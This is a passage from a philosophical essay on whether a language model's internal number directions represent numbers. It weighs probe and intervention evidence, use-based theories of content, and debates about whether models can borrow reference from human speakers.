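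A model that only predicts text might still represent real capitals as a step toward predicting what people write about them. To find out, Williams proposes adjusting a model's states to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjusting them to match how often the names occur together. These two structures differ because people often mention a country together with a city that is not its capital, such as Australia with Sydney. The adjustment that improves the model's performance more would indicate which structure the model exploits.

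Researchers in the studies described here haven't tried this test with numbers, but it should suit them well. They could move a model's states for numerals closer to the spacing of the numbers' logarithms, or closer to a pattern derived from how often the numerals occur together, and then test the model on comparisons and sums. People usually write correct sums, so for most sums the true answer is also the most likely continuation, and both standards of success would give the same result.

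Another advantage of arithmetic over capitals is that most addition problems are unlikely to appear in any text, since there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers alone. A model that adds unfamiliar pairs correctly cannot have memorised each answer, so it must rely on some structure that follows the rules of addition. That structure could still be a digit code rather than the magnitude direction. The direction represents number only if its match with the sizes of numbers contributes to the correct answers.

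Lindsey and colleagues' two paths suggest what such a contribution would look like. If the rough path represents the size of the sum, changing its value from near 92 to near 62 should change the answer from 95 to 65, leaving the last digit the same. Cacioli's intervention shows that the direction has some influence but doesn't show much about what it contributes.

It also matters whether a state represents a number or merely prompts the model to write a numeral. A state that leads Haiku to write "95" might have the content "write 95", which is an instruction and not about a sum. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case that counts against reading all of Haiku's number states this way. When Haiku completes "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push it toward writing "9", but other features respond to the rest of the expression and use the 9 as an intermediate result to get 27, without Haiku writing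 the 9 down.

A theory that explains content by function must also identify what has the function. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* points out that teleosemantics explains the content of states in a system that is already organised, not how the organisation arose. In a brain, cells are at least natural candidates for having a function, but an activation space has infinitely many directions, and researchers choose the one that best fits their probe. They therefore need evidence that the model's later layers use roughly the same direction before asking what it is for.

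### Information that the model does not use

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways researchers talk about representation. In the most permissive sense, any internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. A second sense also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. The strictest sense requires the system to actually use the information.

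Researchers usually test for the middle kind with probes or by comparing distances between states. Baker and colleagues point out that neither method can show that a system uses the information. Most of the evidence for magnitude directions comes from these methods, including the distances among Cacioli's 26 numbers. Researchers test for the strictest kind with interventions. David Chalmers likewise distinguishes an information condition on content from a use condition in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and notes that researchers commonly test the use condition with interventions.

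Different notions suit different research, so Baker and colleagues do not claim that the strictest one is correct. But a direction that the model never uses is a poor candidate for content if the question is what makes a state accurate or inaccurate.

The information a state carries is not enough to fix its content. A state that identifies a numeral carries information about everything that depends on the number, including its value, its logarithm, its last digit and how many letters its English name has. A sufficiently flexible probe could recover any of these. Recovering one would not make it the state's content, because the researcher chose which one to train the probe to find.

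It is also unclear how an unused state could be wrong. Baker and colleagues discuss people who see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain state merely carries information, we could say it correctly represents "a face or an outlet". We can call seeing a face there a mistake only if the state has a job, such as helping the person recognise other people. Similarly, a direction might place the state for 90 beyond the state for 100. If no output depends on the order, the probe's prediction is wrong, but it is hard to say the model has made a mistake about 90.

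The way people train networks makes unused states even less promising as representations. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes each weight according to how the change would affect the model's errors. If a direction never affected any output, training would not have favored any order of states along it, so the order is probably a by-product of something else. On a theory like Shea's, such a direction would have no more content than the number-tuned units of an untrained network.

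However, it is hard to show that a model never uses a direction. The direction may matter for prompts that researchers did not test, or the model may have two codes for magnitude and rely on one when researchers disturb the other. Baker and colleagues note that a state in working memory can have a role even if the person never acts on it. Similarly, a magnitude direction might hold information that the model would use only if a later question required it. The direction might also have had a function early in training and lost it when the model learned a better method. So a single intervention that has no effect is weak evidence that a direction has no content.

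How a representation is used does not settle its content either. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers have known for decades that one part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving things and controls the frog's strike at prey. Researchers still disagree about what that part represents.

### Reference through other speakers

Clarke and Beck's examples of water and gold suggest that people can refer to things without knowing their essential properties. Gross and colleagues reply that such reference typically depends on causal contact with the thing, or on other speakers who already refer to it. They think neither helps explain how the ANS could refer to number.

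Their point about causal contact is open to dispute. The number eight causes nothing, but infants have causal contact with collections of eight things. Clarke and Beck could answer that this is enough to perceive the property of being eight in number. But each collection also has an area and a density, so contact alone does not explain why an ANS state would represent number rather than one of these. Their point about other speakers seems right, because infants and pigeons do not get their ANS states from anyone's words.

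A language model, in contrast, learns numerals from an enormous amount of writing by people who use them to refer to numbers. Whether this lets the model refer to numbers too is part of a wider dispute. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable carrying two people's messages. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually takes the place of one of the people. Bender and Koller think the octopus would not mean coconuts by the signals people use for them, because it has no way to connect those signals with coconuts.

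Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied in 2024 that the words in a model's input have a history of use, so they are not bare signals. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains that, on their view, a word's reference depends mainly on causal and historical links between a community's use of the word and the thing, not on what each speaker knows. People can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him. In an example of Saul Kripke's, many people believe only that Peano discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had discovered earlier, yet they still refer to Peano when they use his name. Mandelkern and Linzen see no reason why ignorance and error should prevent a model from referring if they do not prevent people from doing so.

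*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that reference can depend on facts outside the speaker's mind, but argues that the speaker's intentions also matter. According to Kripke, a person who picks up a name from others must intend to use it for the same thing they do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. The paper concludes that a model's words have no meaning, because a model lacks the right kind of intentions.

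A defender of Mandelkern and Linzen could say that training can replace this intention. Training penalises a model for continuing sentences about seven in ways that people would not, so the model cannot give "seven" a new use as the aardvark's owner does with "Napoleon". This explains why the model's use conforms to other people's, but a photocopier also reproduces numerals faithfully. The numerals on a photocopy refer to numbers because of the people who wrote and read them, and nobody thinks that the photocopier itself refers to anything. To show that a model differs from a photocopier, the defender has to appeal to what the model does with the numerals.

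*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* raises a related worry that an inherited history explains how a model's words connect with earlier human uses, but does not fully explain what it is for the model's own words to refer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another reply to the sceptics, from Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who hold that a concept's meaning depends largely on its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. "Prime number" is one of the survey's examples of a concept that people do not base directly on perception. The survey also reports a 2022 poll in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

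Numbers seem to be the best case for this reply. Nobody could work out which man "Peano" refers to from the name's relations to other words alone, unless some of those words already referred to people and places. But seven's relations to other numbers, such as coming after six and being the sum of three and four, are much of what makes it the number it is. If numbers are positions in a structure, as some philosophers hold, a model that calculates reliably has a grasp of that structure and needs little help from other speakers. It may need more help to connect "seven" with collections of seven things.

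Another objection has less force when applied to numbers. A reviewer suggested to Williams that a model's states might correlate with words, which correlate with things. Williams replies that people often talk about absent, fictional or merely possible things, so the word "coconut" is weak evidence that a coconut is nearby. But "36 + 59 = 95" is true whether or not anyone has 95 things nearby, so their absence does not make the text misleading.

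### From the numeral to the direction

Even if a model borrows the reference of its numerals, its internal directions may still have no content. English speakers have a shared practice of using "16" for sixteen, but they don't use a direction in the fifth layer of Llama for anything, so there is no earlier use of the direction for the model to defer to.

The same gap exists in people. A three-year-old who does not yet understand how counting works may still mean seven by "seven", because adults do. The child's ANS states do not acquire content this way, because the child did not get them from adults. So Gross and colleagues' point about other speakers applies to people who know number words as well as to infants.

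Other speakers could affect the content of internal states indirectly, by determining what counts as success. When people rate a model's answers, they understand "95" as a number and mark down "85" as the wrong sum. Their feedback reinforces states that help the model get the number right. On Shea's theory, such a state could represent the size of a number even though nobody used it to refer. The model need not intend to defer to anyone, because the raters supply the standard.

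This route depends on use, so it would not give content to a direction that no output depends on. It could give content to states that no word in the prompt expresses. For example, the researchers describe a state as "near 92", but nothing in the prompt "36+59=" means that. If the state has this content, it must be because of how it contributes to sums that people would accept as correct.

Something similar could happen in adults. When people guess how many dots they saw, learning the right answer can change which numeral they connect with a given ANS state. Public number words would then help set the standard for whether an adult's estimate is accurate. An infant's ANS has no such standard, so any number content it has must come from evolution or from the infant's own experience with collections.
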